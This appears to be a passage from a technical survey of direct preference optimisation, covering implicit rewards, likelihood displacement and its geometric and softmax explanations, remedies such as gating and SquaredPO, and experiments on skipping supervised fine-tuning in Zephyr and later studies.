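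The proposition holds for any two language models, trained or not, because it follows from the rules of probability. The reward on the right-hand side is the one the model has learned, so if that reward is wrong for many of the possible continuations, the prefix score is wrong too.

The experiments are therefore more informative. Yuan and colleagues used 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, and tested their models by choosing the best of up to 64 solutions to new problems. They scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The implicit reward models did better than Math-Shepherd and six publicly available reward models, and further training on step labels brought no improvement. The method worked with both DPO's paired loss and a simple loss on solutions labelled right or wrong. When the starting model had already been through preference training, they could drop the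 reference model with little or no loss of accuracy. The only variant that got better at solving problems itself was the one that was worst at judging solutions.

Choosing among finished solutions tests whole responses, even if the score comes from the steps. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested the steps directly with ProcessBench, a benchmark that requires a model to locate the error in a solution. They argue that training constrains only the total log-ratio, so how it is divided among the tokens remains "weakly identified", as in the comparison of "aa" with "bb". Their method, prefix-value learning, uses the same log-ratio but trains it at every point in the solution. Each unfinished solution receives the label of the final outcome, and the model learns to predict that label from the average log-ratio so far. A correct first step in a failed solution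 gets a negative label, but across many solutions the labels reflect how often a given beginning leads to success.

The table compares the methods on two base models. ProcessBench scores are F1, which combines how well a method finds errors with how well it recognises correct solutions. The last two columns show the percentage of problems solved by picking the highest-scoring of several solutions, averaged over two test sets.

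| Training of the log-ratio | ProcessBench, 0.6B | ProcessBench, 8B | Best solution, 0.6B | Best solution, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs of solutions | 27.8 | 42.4 | 26.3 | 46.7 |
| Outcome labels, as in Yuan and colleagues | 25.4 | 42.2 | 25.1 | 46.7 |
| Prefix-value learning | 39.1 | 45.6 | 28.1 | 46.8 |

With the larger model, the three methods choose among finished solutions equally well but differ in how well they find errors, so ranking responses well doesn't prove that a method assigns credit to the right tokens. The gap in error finding is much smaller for the larger model, though, and part of it may be due to format. ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently from the training data, so the test also measures how well each method handles unfamiliar text.

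Single tokens remained hard to score even after prefix training. Gao and colleagues cut solutions off at random points, tried the five most probable next tokens at each, and let the model finish. Across 2,500 branches, the change in score from one token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. The size of the accumulated score did better, ranking a successful branch above a failed one 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The 0.02 correlation looks worse than it is because each branch had only one random ending. If a token raised or lowered a 50% chance of success by 3 percentage points, even a perfect score for it would have a correlation of only 0.06 with the outcome.

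The researchers then added the scores to reinforcement learning that already rewarded correct final answers. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 14.5% without token scores, 14.0% with DPO's scores and 16.3% with scores from prefix-value learning. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 33.5%, 34.3% and 36.3%. DPO's scores helped slightly on a small Llama model and hurt on a larger one. They evidently contain some information about which steps matter, but not enough to improve training reliably. The same log-ratio was more useful when it was trained on unfinished solutions as well as complete ones.

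## How implicit rewards move during training

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, which can grow while both implicit rewards fall. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, training might lower the chosen response's log-probability from −20 to −25 and the rejected one's from −22 to −40. The implicit rewards are then $0.1 \times (-5) = -0.5$ and $0.1 \times (-18) = -1.8$, so the margin is 1.3 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.24. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen to −17 and the rejected one had fallen to −32. But the chosen response becomes about 150 times less likely in the first case and about 20 times more likely in the second.

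Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the first outcome likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. Because probabilities add up to 1, other responses become more likely. The chosen response in the example had a probability of only two in a billion, so the probability it loses is negligible. The change at each token matters more. A fall of 5 in log-probability over 50 tokens makes each token about 10% less likely on average, and other tokens at those positions become more likely. Those tokens may lead to a paraphrase, a better answer or a worse one, and the loss does not determine which.

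### What supervised fine-tuning implies about the average

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that a decline is to be expected after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Their argument starts from the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

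The average implicit reward, weighted by the reference probabilities, starts at zero and can never rise above it, because a KL divergence is never negative. In the three-response example from the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are −0.642, 0.051 and 0.744. Their weighted average is −0.157, even though the best response has a positive reward.

The identity therefore applies to the chosen responses only if they resemble samples from the reference model. They do when the reference model is trained on them, as the DPO paper recommends when no SFT model is available. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the average implicit reward of the chosen responses must then go down.

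A slightly more general formula shows how far the conclusion carries over to other kinds of SFT. If $p_w$ is the distribution of chosen responses, then for any reference

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The first term on the right measures how poorly the reference fits the chosen responses. Perfect SFT on those responses makes it zero, so the average cannot rise. If SFT stopped early, used other data or was skipped, the term is positive and the average can rise by up to that amount. It need not rise, because the loss depends only on the margin.

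The third case is the original DPO recipe, which samples both responses from the reference. The average implicit reward over chosen and rejected responses together is then $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, and the average for chosen responses is higher than this by half the mean margin. Suppose we draw pairs independently from the reference in the three-response example, and annotators choose according to the true rewards. Under the optimal policy, the average implicit reward is −0.025 for chosen responses and −0.288 for rejected ones. Slight displacement would therefore occur even if training worked perfectly.

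Rafailov and colleagues tested the effect of SFT with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries. After SFT, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell during DPO while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and that of the chosen responses stayed above zero. They report a similar contrast for contrastive preference learning on a robot bin-picking task, where implicit rewards rose if training skipped behaviour cloning. An untrained robot policy gives the recorded actions low probability, which leaves plenty of room for that probability to rise. Each result is a single comparison on one dataset, and in the language experiment, skipping SFT changed both the starting weights and the reference model.

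Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, varied the amount of SFT instead. They trained a model on the chosen responses for 0, 1 or 10 epochs (passes through the data) before DPO, with the same learning rate in both stages. The more SFT the model had received, the faster its log-probabilities fell once DPO began. The formula above predicts this for the chosen responses, because longer SFT leaves their log-probabilities less room to rise. But log-probabilities also fell for paraphrases and unrelated sentences, which the formula doesn't cover.

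Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models that had skipped SFT, so SFT is not necessary for it. Displacement also doesn't always follow SFT. When they trained instruction-tuned models on sufficiently distinct pairs from other sources, the chosen responses became more likely. The identity limits an average but doesn't explain how a training step lowers the probability of a response that the gradient is supposed to raise.

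### When the two responses pull on the same parameters

DPO's upward and downward pushes have equal weight but act on the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out the effect of one small step, which in terms of log-probabilities is

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

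The chosen response loses probability when the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.7. The overlap is 1.4, so the chosen log-probability changes by −0.4 units and the rejected one by −2.6. The margin still grows by 2.2, because its change equals $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) derives the same equations with separate weights for raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one, which covers losses that treat the responses unequally.

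Jian and colleagues claim a similar guarantee for the difference between the raw probabilities, but it can fail. If the chosen response in the example has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.01, the chosen response's probability falls by far more, which narrows the difference, even though its log-probability falls by less.

The overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ can exceed $\|g_w\|^2$ only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one. SFT on the chosen responses may therefore contribute in another way, by shortening the chosen gradient. A token's gradient with respect to the model's output scores shrinks as its probability approaches 1, so a response the model has already learned well exerts a weaker upward push. Something similar may happen during DPO itself. When Jian and colleagues tracked a small Qwen model, the chosen log-probability rose slowly before declining, and the calculated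 difference $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$ changed from positive to negative. *ACPO* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in the chosen implicit reward for models that process images and text, with a marked decline after step 1,000.

### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt and one-token responses. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

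| Model | Preferred over rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Yes with a leading space, yes |

In the first three rows, where the two tokens have similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues call this catastrophic displacement. In the last row, it went to other spellings of the same answer, and they call this benign. Displacement appeared even with one example, one token and no SFT, so it doesn't require limited model capacity, multiple tokens or training examples, or an SFT stage, which earlier researchers had proposed as causes.

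Their explanation is based on the geometry of the model's internal vectors. A language model summarises the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. The inner product of the two is the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. DPO moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the chosen and rejected token vectors, so if any other token's vector points in that direction, its score also rises.

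Suppose the first coordinate of a token vector measures how negative the word is, and the second how plain it is. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2), which points away from negation because "Never" is the more negative word. A step in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged and raises the score of "Yes" by 4. Training also adjusts the vector for "No" directly, which raises its score, so whether "No" becomes less likely depends on which effect is larger.

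For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2,$$

which has the same form as the condition on gradients, with the sign reversed. They tested it by training models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the order of the scores matched the severity of displacement exactly, and the chosen responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

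The score depends partly on response length. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the overlap. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

In the most serious example, training meant to make models safer led them to refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and did the same with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They labelled refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

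The models already refused most of the prompts, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on such a pair makes one refusal less likely, and because the two refusals overlap, it can make refusals in general less likely. When the researchers trained on each type of pair separately, they found that pairs with two compliant answers also did damage.

This result is troubling because the data followed the original DPO recipe, which should reduce coverage problems but tends to produce very similar pairs. Training would have looked successful to a developer who tracked only the margin.

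### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland trace the lost probability to the softmax function. When the downward push acts alone, one step lowers the rejected token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of these other tokens gets the largest boost. The table shows the effect of a deliberately large step on four possible tokens.

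| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing D down raises A's probability by 0.09. D's probability was only 0.01, so most of A's gain comes from B and C, which were not rejected. Pushing A down instead spreads its probability over all the other tokens. Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token's probability always falls and that the probability of the most likely other token always rises. The remaining tokens can rise or fall depending on the distribution, and they are more likely to fall when it is sharply peaked and the rejected token was already improbable.

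Both conditions are common when a developer reuses a public dataset, because another model's responses may be unlikely under the policy and SFT makes the policy's distribution more peaked. This gives Ren and Sutherland another explanation for the faster decline after ten epochs of SFT, but their experiment can't distinguish it from the limited room for improvement, since both would produce the same result.

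To find out which text gains probability during DPO, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of text. Chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, unrelated answers and scrambled words all became less likely. The exception was the text formed by taking the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen response. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, a larger gain than SFT had produced for the chosen responses, which went from −130 to −90. The most probable tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on them could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

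The model learned the preference while assigning lower probability to nearly every response measured. The chosen response still influenced the outcome, because paraphrases of it lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected response.

Jian and colleagues found the same problem in a small experiment. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a Qwen model and ran DPO with five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out the most probable answer. As intended, the correct answers became more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. But the most probable answer also rose in probability, although it appeared in no pair. DPO can therefore reinforce a mistake if the model's most probable answer is wrong.

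The squeezing proof covers only the downward push on the rejected token, with hidden embeddings held fixed. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that when the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the upward push on the chosen token cancels the boost to other tokens. Squeezing therefore can't explain the "No" and "Never" result, where both tokens answer the same prompt. In longer responses, the preceding text differs after the first word that differs between them, and from there squeezing can act alongside the geometry that Razin and colleagues describe.

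*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to rapid movement along directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature.

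### Interference between pairs

A chosen response can also become less likely because of other pairs in the dataset. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took a single gradient step on one pair, which made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. A response with a similar meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, while unrelated responses barely changed. When they took one step on a whole batch, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

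Their theorem predicts that a response gains probability whenever its win rate in the data is higher than the win rate implied by the policy. A response that appears once and wins has a win rate of 1, and the policy's implied rate is always below 1, so the response should always gain. The theorem treats each response as separately adjustable and predicts that responses outside the data do not change. The falls in the batch must come from something the theorem leaves out, and Kim and colleagues attribute them partly to correlations in meaning. For example, a phrase in one chosen response may also appear in another prompt's rejected response, so training on the second pair counteracts the increase from the first.

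Razin and colleagues found displacement when training on only one pair, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' single-pair result. But Kim and colleagues took only one training step, while Razin and colleagues followed a whole training run. Jian and colleagues observed that the chosen response's implicit reward can rise at first and fall later.

### From SFT to DPO in Pythia-410M

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how the log-probabilities of responses changed between the end of SFT and the end of DPO. They used Pythia-410M and 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The average log-probability fell by 11.90 for chosen responses and by 26.35 for rejected ones, so the gap between them grew by 14.45. The log-probability of the model's most probable text rose by 5.85, which is consistent with squeezing.

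The implicit reward of unrelated responses fell by 27.55, slightly more than that of the rejected ones. Preference training therefore suppressed text that nobody had judged, and did so at least as strongly as it suppressed text that annotators had rejected. The margin of 14.45 alone would not have revealed this. The model was small and trained for several epochs, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over to current systems.

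Mouiche and Bahi compared several remedies in the same setting. The table shows changes in log-probability from the SFT model.

| Method | Growth in margin | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after SFT on chosen and rejected responses | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift, which weakens the rejected term for every pair | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
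| Cal-DPO, which also pulls implicit rewards towards fixed targets | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, with a gate based on the whole response | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

All the methods that kept the probability of chosen responses roughly steady had much smaller margins than DPO. This may not matter much in practice, because part of DPO's larger margin came from pushing the probability of rejected responses far below the level at which the model would ever write them.

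### How the remedies work and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to add an SFT term for the chosen response to the preference loss, as ORPO does by design. This term adds a multiple of $\|g_w\|^2$ to the change in the chosen response's log-probability. In the earlier example, where DPO lowered the chosen log-probability by 0.4 units, an SFT term with a weight above 0.4 would make it rise instead. The SFT term's relative influence grows during training because DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin widens. In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop in refusals. However, the developer has to choose another coefficient, and the model learns to imitate every chosen response, including those that were merely better than a poor alternative.

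Jian and colleagues combine SFT with preference training in a nested optimisation problem. They also add a penalty whenever the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one, because the chosen response's implicit reward can fall only in that case. They report better reasoning accuracy than with DPO, but differentiating the length of a gradient requires second derivatives, which take a lot of compute for large models.

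A developer can remove the pairs that cause trouble without changing the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. This method discards most of the dataset. Refusal is also an unusually narrow skill, so a few clear examples may be enough to teach it.

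Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that similar pairs can still contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It combines these yes-or-no results into an update without using the gradient of a preference loss on those pairs. The method improved length-corrected win rates for several model families, but each update needs many trial changes, and the practical version makes them only in the output layer.

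A different solution, motivated by squeezing, is to stop pushing down responses that are already improbable. Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a number $g$ between 0 and 1, which depends on the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. With the default settings, $g$ is 0.99 when the mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1 and 0.02 when it is 0.02. The gate also prolongs the upward push on the chosen response. In the example at the start of this section, the implicit rewards were −0.5 and −1.8, so DPO would weight the next update by 0.21. With $g = 0.2$, the margin is $-0.5 + 0.36 = -0.14$ and the weight is 0.53.

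The gate's threshold must be chosen carefully. When Mouiche and Bahi combined gating with SFT on both responses and used one threshold for four models, the gate barely activated on Pythia-410M, and the chosen log-probability still fell by 5.42. Weakening the rejected gradient may also discard useful training signal. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds signs that, later in training, learning from rejected responses helps on unfamiliar data, and suggests that this may be why DPO generalises better than SFT.

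Ren and Sutherland instead change the SFT stage. They train on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that DPO pushes down text that the model finds likely, as in the last column of the four-token table. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse, with a win rate of 47% against ordinary SFT as judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, its win rate was 69% as judged by ChatGPT and 60% as judged by Claude. Mouiche and Bahi found that the method didn't stop the chosen responses from falling, but it did reduce the collapse of unrelated text. The two results are compatible because preserving the rest of the distribution can improve answers.

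### Replacing the KL divergence

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace displacement to the KL penalty. An $f$-divergence applies a function $f$ to the ratio $t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and averages the result over responses from the reference policy. The KL divergence uses $f(t) = t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$ (about 0.37). The policy can't bring the ratio to this minimum for every possible response, because its probabilities must add up to 1 and lowering some ratios raises others.

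DPO evaluates only the responses in the data. Pipano and colleagues prove that its loss is equally consistent with an objective that applies the penalty only to those responses. Under that objective, the policy can reduce the penalty by lowering the probability of both responses in a pair and moving it elsewhere. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best policy gives every response in the data at most 37% of its reference probability. To rule this out, the penalty function $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or above.

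The SquaredPO loss uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, where $t$ is a response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. This function is lowest at $t = 1$. The implicit reward becomes $\beta (\log t)/t$, so it drops steeply when a response becomes less likely than under the reference. At half the reference probability, it is twice as negative as in DPO. GPT-4 compared the output of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on Reddit summaries with that of the model before this training.

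| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

With DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, only 4.21% did. SquaredPO therefore protects against training for too long, but it hardly improved on the starting model. One possible reason is that the reward $\beta(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t = e$, so the loss gives no incentive to make a chosen response more than about 2.7 times as likely as before, which is a tiny change for a whole response. Another may be that Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO. They prove only that their condition is necessary, and the chosen responses still lost some probability.

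### When displacement is harmless

A chosen response is usually one of many acceptable answers, so a drop in its probability does no harm if that probability moves to answers that are equally good or better. A policy has to move probability away from the chosen responses to write anything better than them. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is mostly benign in that setting. In the experiment by Pipano and colleagues, the chosen responses had already become less likely after one epoch, when DPO's summaries were still about as good as the starting model's.

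The size of the drop in a preferred response's probability is a poor guide to the harm. In the single-token experiments, Llama's probability for the preferred "Yes" fell by 0.96, but it moved to other ways of writing "yes". Gemma's probability for "No" fell by only 0.21, but some of that went to "yes". Displacement is most dangerous when a small change reverses the meaning of an answer, as with refusals, and when both responses in a pair share the quality the developer wants to keep. Log-probabilities of the chosen responses don't show where the lost probability went, so a developer has to sample new responses from the model and check them.

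## Zephyr and later tests of skipping supervised fine-tuning

In 2023 a team at Hugging Face turned Mistral 7B, a base model, into a chat assistant named Zephyr, using only data from other AI models. Their paper includes an early test of DPO without SFT. Later experiments make its result look much less decisive than it does on its own, partly because what SFT teaches differs from task to task.

### The Zephyr ablation

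In *ZEPHYR*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) ran SFT on about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they used the highest-rated response as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. They also trained versions that left out one of the two stages to see what each contributed.

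| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |

The MT-Bench score is the average rating, out of 10, that GPT-4 gave the model's answers in two-turn conversations. The AlpacaEval score is the share of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 rated the model's answer above one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

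Tunstall and colleagues' comparison has no score for Mistral 7B before any fine-tuning, so it doesn't support their conclusion that without SFT, models are "not able to learn at all from feedback". DPO alone could have improved the base model a lot, a little or not at all. The resulting score of 4.76 is poor, but StableLM-Tuned, which also has 7 billion parameters and did go through SFT, scored only 2.75 on the same benchmark.

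Skipping the SFT stage also left the DPO-only model with less training data, because it never saw the 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. The model trained only at DPO's learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 40 times lower than the $2 \times 10^{-5}$ used for SFT. The lower rate suits small corrections to a working assistant, but it may be too low to turn a base model into an assistant in one pass through the data.

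In the same table, one epoch of DPO after SFT added only 0.36 points on MT-Bench and 0.42 percentage points on AlpacaEval, where each score has an uncertainty of about 1.2 points. The released Zephyr model, trained with three epochs of DPO, did better, scoring 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60% on AlpacaEval. SFT still accounts for most of the difference in scores between the DPO-only model and the released one. More imitation was no substitute for training on comparisons, since a second round of SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses lowered both scores (third row).

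Tunstall and colleagues also found that running SFT for more than one epoch did not help, since longer DPO training then made the model worse. This fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that log-probabilities fall faster during DPO after a longer SFT stage.

### A correct answer that does not stop

The paper's appendix includes a conversation from MT-Bench that suggests what went wrong. The user asks what position you are in if you have just overtaken the second person in a race. The DPO-only model and the model with both stages both answer correctly, in the same words, that you are now second and the other runner is third. But the DPO-only model then endlessly repeats the markers that open a system message, a user's turn and an assistant's turn.

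These markers belong to the chat template, the fixed layout that shows a model who is speaking and where each turn ends. A chat program normally stops generation when the model produces the marker for the end of its turn. A model that doesn't reliably produce that marker keeps generating text until it reaches the length limit.

The follow-up is a trick question about overtaking the last runner, which is impossible because nobody can be behind the last runner. Both models answer as if it were possible. The DPO-only model puts you last and the runner you overtook second to last, while the other puts you just ahead of the last runner. In this conversation, the two models reason about equally well, and their answers differ mostly in format.

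One conversation can't show how much of the drop from 7.00 to 4.76 has this cause. Tunstall and colleagues say that the DPO-only model struggled with the template in its MT-Bench answers generally, but they did not cut its answers at the first stray marker and rescore them, which would have separated bad answers from good answers followed by unwanted text.

Preference pairs are a poor way to teach a model to stop, because the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two responses' implicit rewards, and both responses normally end with the same marker. Suppose training makes this marker 1,000 times as likely after every finished answer. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both rise by 6.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, both implicit rewards rise by 0.69, so the margin and the loss stay the same. Under SFT, the same change would lower the loss by 6.9 on every example.

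The same argument applies to anything the two responses share, such as being in English, addressing the question or using a certain layout. The DPO loss does not directly train the model to do these things, though the model may still pick them up as a side effect because its parameters are shared across tokens. SFT directly trains the model to reproduce everything in its examples.

### KTO and the claim that SFT is optional

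Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is a direct preference method that Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. They claimed that a developer with a good enough base model can skip SFT when using KTO, but not when using DPO.

KTO takes its name from two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. It does not need pairs. Each response carries a label, desirable or undesirable, and receives a score

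$$s = \beta\left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0 \right),$$

where $z_0$ is the average KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy over many prompts. This is the reference point. A response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio is higher than the policy's general drift from the reference. The loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(s)] & \text{if the response is desirable,} \\ \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(-s)] & \text{if it is undesirable,} \end{cases}$$

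and the two coefficients let a developer compensate for having more labels of one kind.

With $z_0 = 2$, $\beta = 0.1$ and both coefficients equal to 1, a response with a log-ratio of 12 has a score $s$ of 1, so the loss is 0.27 if the response is desirable and 0.73 if it is undesirable. The update's strength is proportional to $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$, which is 0.25 at a score of zero and 0.018 at a score of 4 or −4. KTO therefore puts little weight on examples that the policy gets badly wrong, whereas DPO's weight on such pairs keeps rising towards 1. This makes KTO less sensitive to wrong labels, but also slower to learn from hard examples.

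This formula doesn't obviously explain why KTO should work without SFT. Every score is zero at the start of training, so with equal numbers of both labels and equal coefficients, the upward push on the end marker of desirable responses cancels the downward push on the end marker of undesirable ones. KTO therefore starts in the same position as DPO for learning when to end a response. The claim that KTO can skip SFT has to be tested experimentally.

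### Llama and OLMo with and without SFT

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, started from two newer base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They mainly studied how well preference training carries over to a different kind of text, but they ran DPO, KTO and ORPO both with and without an SFT stage first.

In the summarisation experiment, all the human comparisons were between summaries of Reddit posts. Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on both Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-5-nano chose between each model's summary and a human-written one. The table shows the percentage of times it chose the model's summary for Llama-3.1-8B. The rows differ only in the data used for SFT.

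| SFT before preference training | DPO, Reddit | DPO, news | KTO, Reddit | KTO, news | ORPO, Reddit | ORPO, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 41.0 | 64.2 | 47.6 |
| Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 | 81.1 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 35.3 |
| Reddit and news | 87.7 | 68.5 | 60.9 | 55.4 | 60.8 | 57.0 |
| News | 67.8 | 56.8 | 65.1 | 56.4 | 65.0 | 57.1 |

DPO without SFT raised the base Llama model's win rate from 45.0% to 85.2% on Reddit and from 16.0% to 38.3% on news. The conclusion from Zephyr that a base model can't learn from preferences at all therefore doesn't hold in general. Karouzos and colleagues used a DPO learning rate 20 times Zephyr's, which may have helped. However, they trained only small added matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) that usually needs higher learning rates than training the whole model.

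The claim about KTO has slightly more support. On Reddit posts, KTO dropped 2.1 points without SFT and DPO dropped 4.7, so KTO did depend on SFT less. But DPO without SFT still beat KTO with it, which hardly suggests that DPO requires SFT. KTO's learning rate was also less than a tenth of DPO's, so the comparison between the two methods is uneven.

Skipping SFT on Reddit summaries did more harm on news articles, where DPO did 19.8 points worse and KTO 10.1 points worse, even though the SFT data contained no news. SFT may have taught the model the general form of the task, to write a short summary and stop, which then carried over to articles on which the base model was weak. The models with SFT may also have done better because they had an extra epoch of training on summaries. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

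The OLMo results tentatively support the first explanation, or at least suggest that the base model matters. Before fine-tuning, OLMo was about equally good at both kinds of summary, with win rates of 41.8% on Reddit and 39.1% on news. After DPO or KTO on Reddit preferences, its two win rates differed by less than 1.5 points, both with and without SFT on Reddit summaries. A base model that already handles the new kind of text seems to have less need for SFT to teach it the form.

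ORPO, by contrast, scored higher without SFT on both kinds of text. Its loss contains an SFT term, so the run without a separate SFT stage still imitated the chosen summaries. The run that started from the Reddit SFT model barely changed that model's scores of 59.6% and 36.1%. Karouzos and colleagues gave the comparison term a weight of only 0.1, so this run was close to a second epoch of SFT.

### The wrong SFT can be worse than none

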